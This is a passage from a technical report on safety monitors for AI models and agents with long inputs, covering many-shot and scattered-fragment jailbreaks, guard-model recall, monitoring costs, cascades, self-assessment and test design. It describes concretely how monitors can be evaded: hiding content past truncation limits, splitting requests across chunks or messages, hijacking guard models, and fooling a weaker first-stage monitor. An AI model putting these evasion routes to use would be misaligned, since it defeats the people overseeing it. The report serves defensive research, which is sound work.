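The left side falls as a harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ reflects the model's initial resistance, $\alpha$ measures how quickly further examples reduce it, and $K$ is the limit the curve approaches. Training the model to respond safely to such prompts raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, so the attack still worked but needed more examples. If $K$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, for instance, an attacker needs four times as many examples when $C$ doubles, and a longer context window can hold them.

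Models also improved at harmless tasks along similar curves as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack relies on the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which would make the attack hard to prevent without making the model less useful.

Changing the prompt stopped the attack more effectively than training did. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut this to 2%, while adding examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left for later work how these changes affect ordinary use.

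In these experiments, more examples also meant a longer prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) separated the two by varying the number of examples within prompts of the same length. The number of examples affected when the success rate began to rise, but length largely determined the overall pattern, with a sharp increase near 131,000 tokens. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues found that some sets of examples failed where equally large sets succeeded.

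Later models proved more resistant. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview were only slightly susceptible on requests for help with misuse. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) measured success rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 under many-shot attacks with 256 examples. The paper's defence adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question, and it kept the rates at or below about 2.1% and 2.5%.

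The same study offers an explanation for both the attack and the defence. In two small open models, each added example moved the activations for a harmful question further from the region associated with refusals. The defence adds an example of a refusal, which is meant to move them back towards that region. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt and 4.2% when it came at the end. This may be why the refusals in the 2024 test, which came first, had so little effect.

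### Guard models on buried and many-shot attacks

Many-shot prompts should be easy for a monitor to catch because they are full of harmful text. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested six guard models on 320 many-shot inputs (26,278 words on average) and 960 NINJA inputs (4,558 words on average). The table shows the models' recall before and after the two mitigations described earlier: splitting the input into chunks and sharpening selected attention heads.

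| Guard model | Many-shot, unmodified | Many-shot, chunking | Many-shot, sharpening | NINJA, unmodified | NINJA, chunking | NINJA, sharpening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 75.00% | 100% | 80.94% | 60.31% | 99.27% | 80.73% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 75.62% | 100% | 76.56% | 35.21% | 67.71% | 53.02% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 80.62% | 100% | 90.00% | 53.54% | 70.00% | 66.56% |
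| PolyGuard-7B | 99.69% | 100% | 100% | 75.73% | 75.73% | 80.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 96.35% | 95.73% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.62% | 100% | 31.56% | 72.71% | 78.44% | 74.38% |
| Mean | 73.59% | 100% | 79.84% | 65.00% | 81.25% | 75.17% |

On many-shot inputs, the six monitors' mean recall fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at about 64,000. Qwen3Guard caught all 320 attacks and PolyGuard missed only one, so the other four must have averaged less than 10% at the longest length. Even the longest inputs had at most 58,004 words, which would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window.

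YuFeng-XGuard flagged 34 of the 320 attacks, but 88.1% of its outputs, or about 282, were unreadable, and the study counted each of these as a miss. It flagged 34 of the roughly 38 attacks for which it gave a readable answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the unreadable outputs to the examples in the prompt taking over the guard model's response. A guard model is itself a language model, so an attack meant to change the protected model's behaviour can also stop the guard model from giving a verdict.

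Excluding YuFeng-XGuard raises mean recall on many-shot inputs from 73.59% to 86.2%. Treating every unreadable output from YuFeng-XGuard as a flag would have caught about 99% of these attacks, but it might also have raised many false alarms on long, harmless conversations.

Chunking raised recall to 100% on many-shot inputs for every guard model, probably because harmful examples appear throughout the prompt and give the monitor many chances to flag one. The gain was smaller on NINJA inputs, which fits this explanation because a buried request gives the monitor far fewer chances.

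Neither set contains harmless inputs, so these figures don't reflect the extra false alarms that chunking caused on Chen and colleagues' main test.

The guard models missed about a third of the NINJA inputs, while most of the models in Fu and colleagues' test almost always responded safely to buried requests. The two studies used different requests and filler, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a small guard model can be easier to defeat with buried text than the larger model it protects.

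### Requests scattered across the input

Fu and colleagues also split each of the 100 requests into two, three or four fragments, none of which was a complete harmful request, and scattered them through the books. They then used a neutral question to ask the model to combine the information. They did not use an external monitor, so the results concern only the models' own safety behaviour.

| Filler | Safe responses, request left whole | Safe responses, request scattered |
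|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Splitting the request reduced safe responses much more than adding length did. Splitting alone lowered their share by 45 percentage points. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop came within the first 16,000 tokens.

Results also varied widely between models. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses to 78% of the scattered requests and Gemini 3 Flash to 6%. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's safe-response rate rose from 44% without filler to 60% with it. Some of that increase may have come from the model failing to assemble the fragments, since an incomplete answer counts as safe.

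Fu and colleagues argue that the models usually find the fragments but don't recognise the assembled request as harmful. In OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, the position of the fragments made little difference, which suggests that finding them isn't the main problem. Raising this model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its share of safe responses from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens and from 72% to 92% without filler, so extra reasoning reduced the effect of length but didn't remove it.

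A monitor that judges chunks separately is unlikely to catch a harmful request scattered across them, because no single chunk shows the harm. But the model has to assemble the request to answer it, and its answer may bring the evidence together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system, which checked prompts and answers separately, by scattering requests through harmless material or having the model disguise its answers. The replacement judges each answer together with its prompt. Scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to respond, and disguised answers were easier to interpret alongside the prompt.

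People trying to break the earlier system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found two in 226,000 queries to the replacement, or 0.0089 per thousand. At the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four weaknesses, so finding two is only weak evidence of an improvement.

Defeating both safeguards can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between them suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

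A user can also split a harmful goal across several messages to an agent. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes an external monitor that judges the whole conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this idea on simulated agent sessions that split each harmful task into harmless-looking steps. A monitor that read the full history caught 95.6% of the harmful sessions, while one that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4%. Both had a false-positive rate of at most 10%, which would be high for ordinary traffic.

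The full-history monitor judged the intent of the tasks as a whole, and it did no better than chance on a different attack, in which a tool result contained the harmful instruction. When Pramod and colleagues had it judge the agent's current action instead, using the same history, it caught 94.3% of the split tasks and 99.7% of the attacks through tool results. A monitor's accuracy can therefore depend as much on what it has to judge as on how much it reads.

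### Content beyond what the monitor reads

An attacker can place harmful content past a monitor's input limit, where the truncation described earlier keeps the monitor from reading it. The defence is again to cover the whole input or treat any unread part as a skipped check. Hiding content this way does not weaken the model's refusal, so the attacker still needs another method to get the model to comply with a request it would normally decline.

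A monitor that checks each chunk separately can read the whole input and still miss a harmful request scattered across several chunks. Builders who expect all of these attacks therefore need a monitor that examines each chunk and then considers the chunks together.

*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector of this kind. It decodes disguised text, splits long inputs into chunks, has a model screen each one, and combines the evidence across chunks to recover requests that were split up. With GPT-5.2, this raised recall from 59.57% to 98.00% on prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, while the false-positive rate rose from 1.67% to 2.00%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of chunking from that of the other steps, or show how recall changes as inputs grow.

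## The computing cost of monitoring longer inputs

A monitor that examines every chunk and then considers the chunks together does more work than one that reads the input once. Whether an operator can afford this depends on how the cost compares with that of the model it monitors. The useful measure is therefore a cost ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{cost of monitoring}}{\text{cost of running the monitored model}}$$

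If monitoring adds only 2% to the cost of a service, the operator can probably monitor everything. Kramár and colleagues warn that checking every exchange with a comparably capable language model could double the cost. Smaller monitors add less, but the increase can still be substantial. According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%.

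### One reading, whole or in chunks

A language model's cost for reading $L$ tokens is roughly

$$C(L) = aL + bL^2$$

The term $aL$ covers the computation for each token on its own, and $bL^2$ covers attention between tokens. The two are equal at a length of $a/b$ tokens. If that length is 100,000, attention adds 4% to the computation for a 4,000-token input, but multiplies the computation for a million-token input by 11.

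Chunking leaves the linear term alone and shrinks the other. Reading $L/W$ chunks of $W$ tokens costs

$$\frac{L}{W}\,(aW + bW^2) = aL + bLW$$

The table continues the example for a million tokens. The small monitor has half as many layers as the monitored model, and each layer is half as wide. In a standard design, $a$ is proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, and $b$ to the number of layers times their width. The small monitor therefore has an eighth of the monitored model's $a$ and a quarter of its $b$.

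| Monitor | Cost, in multiples of the monitored model's $aL$ | Cost ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same size, whole input | 11 | 100% |
| Same size, chunks of 4,000 tokens | 1.04 | 9.5% |
| Small, whole input | 2.63 | 24% |
| Small, chunks of 4,000 tokens | 0.135 | 1.2% |

On very short text, the small monitor would use about 12.5% as much compute as the larger model. This ratio nearly doubles at a million tokens because shrinking a model reduces the compute used for attention less than the compute used for everything else. An operator who measures the ratio on short prompts could therefore underestimate the compute needed to read long ones in full.

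The figures leave out overlap, repeated instructions and the text that either model writes. They also assume standard attention. Many recent models use local or compressed attention, which makes $b$ smaller and reduces the savings from chunking.

Token counts can overstate the computation that chunking adds. Chen and colleagues' chunked guard models processed 2.94 times as many tokens as a single reading of 32,768 words, but the total computation rose by a smaller factor because attention requires less work per token in a short chunk than in the full text.

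### Rereading a growing transcript

Repeated checks help a monitor catch harmful actions while they are recent, but they can cost far more than a single reading. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions of 2,000 tokens each, producing a million-token transcript. A monitor that rereads everything after each action processes 2,000 tokens at the first check, 4,000 at the second and a million at the last. The total is

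$$2{,}000 \times \frac{500 \times 501}{2} = 250.5 \text{ million tokens}$$

Checking after every tenth action reduces this to 25.5 million tokens. In general, $n$ evenly spaced checks process a total of $L(n+1)/2$ tokens. The figures in the last column below are for a monitor that uses 2% as much compute per token as the agent, and they leave out the quadratic term.

| Checks | Tokens the monitor processes | Cost ratio |
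|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, at the end | 1 million | 2% |
| 50, after every tenth action | 25.5 million | 51% |
| 500, after every action | 250.5 million | 501% |

A monitor with a fiftieth of the agent's cost per token can therefore cost five times as much as the agent.

Doubling the session to 1,000 actions quadruples the monitor's reading, to just over a billion tokens, if it rereads the transcript after every action. If the number of checks stayed at 500, the reading would only double, but each check would cover two new actions instead of one. A monitor could also check only when the transcript has doubled in length. That would keep the total below two million tokens, but the agent could complete half its session between the last two checks.

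### What a KV cache saves

Most of the 250.5 million tokens are text the monitor has already processed. For each token, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses in attention when processing later tokens. A KV cache stores these lists so the model can continue from the same text without processing it again. With a cache, if the monitor's question and verdict take 200 tokens, the monitor processes 2,200 new tokens at each check, or 1.1 million over the whole session.

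A monitor can reuse its cache only if the new input begins with exactly the same tokens as the stored one. Questions can therefore go after the transcript without affecting the stored part. Changing an instruction at the start forces the monitor to process everything again, as does dropping the oldest text to make room for new actions. A cache also works only with the model that created it, so a separate monitor can't use the agent's cache and has to process the transcript once to build its own.

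After each verdict, the monitor also has to discard its question and return to the end of the transcript. Some models can't return to exactly that point. Freeman (2026), in *On Ollama, a model's memory type and its runner decide how much*, tested 15 models on a personal computer, using a system prompt of about 3,755 tokens. Eight store separate entries for each token and reused the processed prompt in nearly every new conversation. The other seven carry a running state that software can restore only from a saved checkpoint. Most of these seven reprocessed about 1,000 tokens each time, which would hardly matter in a long transcript, but two reprocessed the whole prompt on the first new conversation.

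Attending to earlier text still takes computation with a cache, because each new token draws on everything before it. Writing is also resource-intensive because the model has to read the entire cache from memory for every token it writes, as Diogo (2026) explains in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*. A monitor that answers "true" or "false" reads the cache only once or twice per check. If it instead reasons for 1,000 tokens at each of 500 checks, it reads the cache 500,000 times, and the cache holds about half a million tokens on average. Caching therefore lets a monitor give frequent short verdicts with little computation, but it saves much less on the longer reasoning that usually raised recall in Martin and Roger's tests.

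The cache also takes up memory while the agent works, which used to be a serious obstacle. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a model reading a million tokens before 2022 would have needed more than 130 terabytes on top of its weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model released in September 2026, needs 890 megabytes. The saving came partly from no longer storing a full table of attention scores and partly from smaller caches.

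An operator's savings also depend on who runs the model. Diogo argues that rereading a cache costs a provider almost nothing extra, but providers charge their customers for it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, checking after every action in the example would cost as much as processing about 26 million uncached tokens. That is close to the price of checking after every tenth action without a cache.

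Small failures in caching are also expensive. Diogo priced a set of recorded coding sessions using Claude Fable 5's prices. The total was $1.07 million if the cache always worked and $1.97 million if it worked 89% of the time, the rate reported for Claude Code. Another estimate of Claude Code's rate is 95%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade cuts costs by running the expensive monitor on only some inputs. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a probe gives each prompt a score $s$, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

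$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\
\text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\
\text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

The probe decides the clear cases and leaves the uncertain ones to the language model. If the probe has a cost ratio of $r_1$, the language model has a ratio of $r_2$, and a share $f$ of the inputs reaches the language model, the total is

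$$R = r_1 + f\,r_2$$

The cascade uses 2.1% as much compute as the monitored model when the probe uses 0.1%, the language model uses 25% on each input it checks, and 8% of inputs score between the thresholds and go to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more inputs to the language model, which increases the compute used.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They also report that sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. If those prompts were of average length, this would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending every prompt to Flash, so the two results probably come from different thresholds, or Flash received shorter prompts than average.

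A system that uses less compute can be more accurate when its two monitors make different mistakes. If the probe gives a prompt an extreme score and classifies it correctly, but Flash would misclassify it, sending the prompt to Flash makes the verdict worse. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error.

The advantage over Flash is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap in most settings. The test prompts included the set averaging more than 900,000 tokens, but the cascade's result is a single error figure for all kinds of prompt. Missed long attacks count for very little in that figure, so it doesn't measure how well the cascade handles a million tokens.

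Length can also increase $f$. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts at its chosen threshold. A cascade that sent all of these to a language model would save little computation on long inputs, even if it saved nearly all of it on short ones.

The share of inputs that reaches the language model can therefore be misleading. Suppose a service receives 990 inputs of 2,000 tokens and 10 of a million tokens. If the probe escalates 5% of the short inputs and half of the long ones, about 5.5% of inputs reach the language model, but those inputs contain 43% of all tokens. A builder should calculate $f$ by tokens, or by computation if attention accounts for a large part of it.

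Sending only suspicious chunks to the second monitor avoids much of this computation, but removes the context needed to judge evidence spread across the input. With either design, the second monitor never receives text that the first confidently labels harmless. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may need to fool only the weaker monitor.

### Measured savings at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues compared ways to reuse the monitored model's computation. One was a probe with a moving average, which they assumed for illustration used 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model. It performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Another method retrained only a copy of the model's final layer. It used an illustrative 4.25% and performed about as well as a classifier that used 25%. The company didn't publish the actual figures for methods that depend on its models' confidential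 designs.

They then used these less compute-intensive methods to screen prompts for a full-size classifier. Either method cut the computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Prompts that scored below a single threshold passed as harmless, and the rest went to the full-size classifier. The tests used models from the Claude 3 generation and did not separate results by prompt length.

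*Constitutional Classifiers++* later reported measurements from a system meant for everyday use. The table compares four designs, and its last column gives the share of all production queries that each would refuse.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier system, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
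| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language-model classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The formula for total compute explains the last reduction. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total was about 0.055. This is roughly an eightfold saving, as the study reports.

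An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the first system in the table added the same amount, the probe cascade would add about 0.8%. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the cascade combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45.

The last system's lower rate of serious weaknesses is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that using less computation didn't greatly reduce robustness than that it improved robustness.

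The study does not report computation or refusal rates separately for long and short exchanges. It estimates 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one open model and about 8 billion for a small language model, but these estimates leave out attention, the part that depends on input length. Including attention would widen the gap on long inputs.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI extends the cascade for its internal agents. Layer 0 uses activation probes, layer 1 uses a model-based reviewer, layer 2 uses an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond after these layers.

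Each layer can cost more than the one before if it receives much less work. In an invented example, probes cost 0.1% of the monitored agents, a reviewer costing 20% examines 5% of activity, and an investigative agent costing twice as much as the monitored agents examines 0.2%. The total is

$$0.1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% + 0.002 \times 200\% = 1.5\%$$

OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity adds computation that better probes can't remove. If the sample goes to the same reviewer, it adds almost another percentage point.

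### Self-assessment by the monitored model

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a way to monitor a conversation using its existing KV cache. The method adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and what priority the conversation should have for human review. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it isn't included in the rest of the conversation.

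With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so any misuse that both missed would not lower them.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the monitor adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model on real traffic. It also reports that recall rose from about 16% with the smallest of four models to 96% with the largest, at the same false-positive rate. A company that deploys a more capable model therefore also gets a better monitor, whereas it would have to improve a separate small classifier independently.

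Self-assessment can save a lot of computation in long sessions. Claude can judge each response while it is recent, using all the available history, without another model having to process that history. The overall figures don't separate long conversations from short ones, so the recall at a million tokens is less certain than the saving in computation. Compaction would also limit the assessment to whatever remains in Claude's context.

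When Claude assesses its own conversations, the check is less independent than one by a separate monitor. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to answer may also persuade it that the conversation is safe. A separate monitor may be less capable, but it won't necessarily make the same mistake.

Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations overall. If the failures were independent, 2.2% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer without being flagged. If self-assessment missed every conversation in which the model complied, the figure would be 10%, even with the same overall recall of 78%. Recall therefore matters most on conversations where the model gave harmful help.

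According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks live reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in tests. The attackers could see when they were blocked and try another wording. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by organisation each night, so attackers get no immediate feedback. In one case, this revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

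Repeated misuse is easier to catch this way than a single dangerous conversation, because the monitor doesn't have to flag every case. But at a 1% false positive rate, an ordinary customer with 10,000 conversations would get about 100 false flags, so the system needs to account for the share of conversations flagged and the severity of the flags, as well as their number.

Self-assessment is a sensible extra monitor for misuse by users, where the model has no obvious reason to hide what happened. It is a poor choice as the only monitor for an agent that may itself be deceptive. O'Shei expects operators to combine it with fixed controls that the model can't get around by persuasion. A separate model that keeps its own cache would take more compute but provide a second judgement.

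### Cheaper computation and longer transcripts

The memory needed for a million tokens has fallen much faster than context windows have grown. It fell about 150,000-fold, three.dev estimates, while windows grew 125-fold, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. This makes long inputs practical for monitors, but also for the agents they monitor.

Cheaper computation alone doesn't change the cost ratio. If a unit of computation costs $p$, the monitor uses $Q_m$ units and the agent uses $Q_a$, then

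$$R = \frac{p\,Q_m}{p\,Q_a} = \frac{Q_m}{Q_a}$$

A tenfold fall in $p$ cuts both bills by 90%. If the operator then runs ten times as many agents, total spending returns to its old level and the monitor's share is unchanged. That share falls only if monitoring needs less computation relative to the agent's work. This can happen if small models learn to recognise harm that only a large model could recognise before, or if the monitor reuses more of the agent's computation.

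The amount of computing a monitor uses as transcripts grow depends on how it reads them. In the table, a transcript ten times as long contains ten times as many agent actions of the same size. The table counts the tokens processed and leaves out the computing used for attention.

| Monitoring method | Increase in monitor's tokens | Change in cost ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading, whole or in chunks | 10-fold | None |
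| Fixed number of full readings | 10-fold | None |
| Full reading after every action, no cache | About 100-fold | About 10-fold |
| Check after every action, with a cache | About 10-fold | Almost none |

Even if prices fell tenfold, rereading the transcript without caching would cost ten times as much as before. The same price drop could offset the added cost of a cached monitor, provided the monitor doesn't write longer answers as the transcript grows.

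Oversight can keep up computationally with longer inputs if the monitor processes each token a limited number of times, sends a steady share of tokens to the compute-heavy stages, and stays accurate without growing faster than the agent. It falls behind if long inputs trigger more escalations, if the monitor rereads old text at every action, or if detecting subtler harm requires a model as large as the agent plus extensive reasoning. A low ratio of monitoring compute to agent compute is not reassuring if the operator achieved it by accepting more misses.

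### The limit on human review

People don't read faster when computation gets cheaper. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 40 to 53 hours to read a million tokens. A reviewer therefore has a week of reading to do if a monitor only flags the transcript as harmful, but may need just ten minutes if it correctly identifies the harmful action.

The number of alerts matters as much. Suppose reviewers can handle 200 alerts a day and nearly all transcripts are harmless. As the number of transcripts grows, the operator has to raise the threshold to stay within that limit. The table uses the same bell curves as the earlier chunking example, in which the monitor had 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

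| Transcripts per day | Highest affordable false-positive rate | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 67% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.002% | 45% |

As with chunks, recall falls only because the threshold rises. The operator could prevent the drop in recall by hiring more reviewers or improving the monitor, but buying more computation for the same monitor wouldn't help.

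A large review can still be manageable when flags are rare and easy to sort. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the human messages in those chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Most of the conversations were short, and staff could set aside most flags by their source. An operator reviewing long agent sessions from unknown customers would have neither advantage.

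Automated investigators, like those in OpenAI's middle layers, can take over some of this work from people. They can open the relevant files, check what the user requested and discard obvious false alarms. But if they dismiss a correct flag, the people who have to act on it will never see it.

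## Testing a monitor at the length where it will be used

An operator choosing between these designs needs to know how accurate they are on the operator's own inputs, but most published figures come from much shorter text. Standards bodies don't yet offer a ready-made test. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, the American standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

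### Choosing lengths and fixing the threshold

The operator should start by measuring the lengths of real inputs over a few weeks, counting tokens with the monitor's tokenizer. The median, the 99th percentile and the maximum are more useful than the average. If 99% of inputs have 2,000 tokens and 1% have a million, the average is about 12,000, even though no input has that length.

Test lengths should then rise to the maximum the service accepts, for example 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million tokens. The maximum matters even if ordinary users rarely reach it, because an attacker can. Testing just below and just above every documented input limit also helps, because silent truncation would appear there as a sudden drop in recall.

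The next step is to set the threshold using harmless inputs that aren't part of the test. Pramod and colleagues scored monitors from 0 to 1 on how well they timed their flags. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, choosing the threshold on the test data itself raised the score by about 0.12 on average.

At each length, the operator can report recall at two thresholds. Recall at the threshold already used for short text shows how the monitor will perform if nobody adjusts it, and recall at a threshold set on harmless inputs of the same length shows how well it could perform after adjustment.

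### Harmful cases and their harmless twins

The tester then places the same harmful passages at several positions in each length of text. Chen and colleagues used five evenly spaced positions, from the start of the text to the end. The passages should include obvious attacks, dangerous actions that look like normal work, and breaches of a rule the user set. The tester should report results for each kind separately, because reminders and fine-tuning helped with obvious attacks on coding agents but not with subtle ones.

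Every harmful input also needs a harmless version that is identical except for the harm. *Paranoid Monitors* made some harmless versions by deleting the harmful payment and others by changing the wrong recipient back to the right one. Changing a detail is usually better, because deletion also removes an action and shortens the transcript. If the harm is an upload to a stranger's server, the harmless version could keep the same command but replace the address with the user's own backup address.

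Small flaws in the twins can ruin a test. An early version of the benchmark in *The Oversight Gap* asked monitors to detect when an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values. Two frontier models had nevertheless approved all 40 types of case as fair. Fixing the flaw overturned three of the study's findings. The repaired version chooses at random which value belongs to which customer. A tester can look for similar flaws by checking whether a trivial rule, such as flagging the longer transcript, can tell the twins apart.

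Pramod and colleagues added another kind of twin, in which the agent receives the same harmful request but refuses it. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at once. A test with only ordinary harmless work wouldn't reveal these false alarms, and an operator whose agents often refuse harmful requests could get many of them.

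### Harm spread over many steps

Some test cases should require the monitor to combine several distant facts to detect the harm, as with the trip that exceeded its budget. The distance between those facts matters as well as the total length. A tester can place the spending limit and the payments 1,000 tokens apart, then 100,000 tokens apart, while keeping the transcript the same length. Pramod and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale by inserting unrelated harmless requests into about half of the gaps between harmful steps.

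Testers also need to record when the monitor first flags each of these cases. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to stop it from sending the passwords.

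A monitor with high recall can still score poorly on this measure. The monitor that read the full history and judged the intent of the tasks caught 95.6% of the harmful sessions, but at best 16.6% of its first flags were timely. Most of the others came too early. The highest share of timely first flags for any monitor in the comparison was 49.5%. Timeliness matters more than recall for a monitor that blocks actions, but a late flag is acceptable from one that reviews finished sessions.

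### Truncation, refusals and unreadable answers

A monitor can also fail to give a verdict, and long inputs can make this more common. The tester should count truncated inputs, refusals and unreadable answers separately, for both harmful and harmless inputs.

Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 harmful inputs, clears 10 and gives no usable verdict on 20. Its recall is 70% if the software lets those 20 through and 90% if it sends them to a reviewer. Leaving them out of the calculation gives 87.5%, which is not the recall under either policy. If the monitor also gives no verdict on 20% of harmless inputs, sending every input without a verdict to reviewers would be very expensive.

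Even OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which lost the least recall in Chen and colleagues' tests, gave unreadable answers on 6.5% of the longest texts. Some of its apparent misses may therefore have been formatting failures.

Answers that stop at an output limit need the same treatment. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), a study of AI models that overstep their instructions, found 44 such answers among 600 test episodes with one model. Of these, 43 had a label other than "positive". The researchers hadn't checked whether the answers were already complete when they stopped, so some of those labels could be wrong.

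### Padded and naturally long transcripts

By padding a short transcript, a tester can change the amount of text around a harmful action while keeping the action itself constant. Chroma also kept its retrieval tasks simple to isolate the effect of length. Adding the repeated-needle control used with guard models can help separate the effect of length from that of dilution.

But padding also changes what the agent appears to be doing. *Paranoid Monitors* scored how similar the order of actions in its padded transcripts was to the order in the originals, with 1 meaning no change. From the shortest transcripts to the longest, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.43 for payments to a wrong address and rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for split payments. So if a monitor did worse on wrong addresses than on split payments in long transcripts, the padding could be responsible. Filler can also contain clues by accident.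 An automatic check in *The Oversight Gap* found two filler passages that included possible answers.

Naturally long transcripts avoid these distortions, but nobody knows in advance what they contain. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI agents doing AI research that produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person more than 500 hours to read. Its tool, built at the UK AI Security Institute, puts events, subagent activity and labels written by a language model on one timeline, so that people can check the labels against the transcript. If the labelling model misses the same harm as the monitor and nobody checks its labels, the monitor's recall will look too high.

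Testers can use padded transcripts to measure how recall changes with length, and long records of ordinary work to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms in practice. They can also change a single action in a real long session, which preserves its natural structure while letting them know what the monitor should report. If false-positive rates differ between padded and natural transcripts of the same length, the padding is probably affecting the monitor.

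### Lost ability or a shifted threshold

A monitor's recall can fall on long inputs without the monitor becoming worse at recognising harm. In the invented example below, two monitors perform equally well on short inputs. On long inputs, monitor A gives all texts lower scores, while monitor B gives lower scores only to harmful texts.

| Monitor and input | Recall, original threshold | False-positive rate, original threshold | Recall with the false-positive rate reset to 1% |
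|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A or B, short | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| A, long | 37% | Below 0.001% | 95% |
| B, long | 37% | 1% | 37% |

Both monitors have the same recall at the original threshold, but Monitor A needs only a lower threshold for long inputs. Monitor B separates harmful texts from harmless ones less accurately when inputs are long, so lowering its threshold would add false alarms.

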